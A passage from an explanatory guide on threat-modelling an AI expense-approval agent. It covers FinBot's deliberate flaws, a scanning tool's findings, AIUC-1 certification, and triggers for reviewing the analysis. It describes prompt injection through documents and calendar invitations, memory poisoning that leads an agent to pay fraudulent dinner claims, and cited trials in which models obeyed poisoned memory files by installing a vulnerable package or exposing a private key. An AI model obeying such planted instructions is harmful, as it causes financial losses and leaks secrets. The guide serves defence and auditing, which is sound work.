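| New suppliers get approved status automatically. | Probably not. |
| When the model is unavailable, backup rules can approve an invoice despite a suspected injection. | Only if the team had drawn the backup route. |

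The example agent's developers could look for the same faults by searching their code for anything that changes the standing instructions, any setting that disables a check, and what the program does when the model's provider is offline. They would still need the diagram and the list of assumptions, because FinBot's code can't show whether a reviewer opens the receipt or what limit a real bank enforces.

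FinBot is an easy target for such a tool, since comments in its code label some of the flaws as intentional. Praxen's second *FinBot Analysis Report* (2026), from a week later, found the same two routes and the same missing log, but it listed 14 findings instead of 15 and rated seven as critical instead of five. It used a reworded list of 20 rules, which may explain some of the difference. A team should confirm each finding in the code and ignore small changes in the totals. Praxen comes from the security company Exabeam, whose chief AI officer founded and co-chairs the OWASP project behind FinBot, so this was not an independent trial of the tool.

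### Certification and the AIUC-1 crosswalk

A customer or insurer may want an outsider's opinion of an agent. Certification under AIUC-1 can provide one. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with about fifty requirements. Schneider explains that an accredited auditor issues a certificate valid for one year and repeats tests every quarter. The company also revises the standard quarterly. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company.

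OWASP's *AIUC-1*, published on May 25, 2026, is a crosswalk, a table that matches the standard's requirements to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications in both directions. Schneider quotes its warning that it "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". For example, the crosswalk lists logging as a primary requirement for memory poisoning, but even a perfect log would not have stopped the agent from paying for the four Harbour Grill dinners.

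The crosswalk also lists eight areas that the standard didn't cover or only partly covered. By Schneider's account, the July 2026 release partly or largely filled all eight gaps. Transaction limits and a detailed log of tool calls now apply by default, but the standard still doesn't require a kill switch or a check on the structure of what passes between an agent and its model. The form between the expense agent's reading and deciding calls appears to be a check of this second kind. An auditor who followed the standard might therefore never ask about the form, and a colleague might later remove it as unnecessary. Schneider advises writing down which attack path each such control blocks.

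A company whose agent serves only its own staff probably doesn't need the certificate. It could use the crosswalk to check the completed register for omissions. If it started with the requirements instead, it might produce evidence for all of them and still overlook an attack path specific to its agent.

### When to reopen the analysis

Leath and Huang argue that the first assessment is often thorough but soon becomes outdated as developers add tools, rewrite prompts and connect new memory systems. Some changes should therefore automatically trigger a review of the analysis.

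| Change | What could go wrong | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or version | It may follow instructions that the old one ignored. | Every test that involves the model, including honest claims |
| A new tool, such as the merchant lookup | It may bring in a stranger's text or complete a harmful pair. | The diagram, the permission table and the pairs of tools |
| An increase in the $250 limit to $500 | Path A's remaining loss doubles to $2,500. | The register's losses and the head of finance's approval |
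| A new document source, such as calendar invitations to confirm dinner guests | Outsiders can write the invitations. | The list of entry points and the marker phrase test |
| An incident or near miss | The attack may have used a path that nobody traced. | The attack trees, with a new test that reproduces the incident |

A newer model can be less secure in some respects. In the single-session trials in *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.2 never installed a vulnerable software package that its memory files recommended, while GPT-5.5 installed it 80% of the time. GPT-5.2 had accepted the instruction as legitimate but didn't carry it out. *WASP* calls this kind of protection "security by incompetence", and it disappears when a company upgrades to a more capable model. However, GPT-5.5 never exposed the private key, while GPT-5.2 exposed it in 30% of trials.

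Software can catch some of these changes. TITO, a tool by Leath, compares the threats in a proposed code change with those in the existing version and can block the change if it adds a serious threat. But it analyses only code, so it wouldn't detect if someone at the bank raised the payment limit or the HR system began returning salaries again. The team needs a person in finance and another in HR who will report such changes.

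Even with these triggers, some changes will go unreported. The following signs suggest that a threat model has gone stale:

- The service account has a permission that the diagram doesn't show.
- A saved prompt contains text that is missing from the list of entry points.
- The latest test results are for a model the company no longer uses.
- An assumption has been "Unchecked" for months.
- The owner of a register row has left or doesn't know about the row.
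- Reviewers have started handling claims in a way the diagram doesn't show, such as approving them by email.

Checking for all six takes a morning. The developers can do it every quarter by exporting the real permissions, saving the prompts from a few test claims and watching a reviewer work through the queue.
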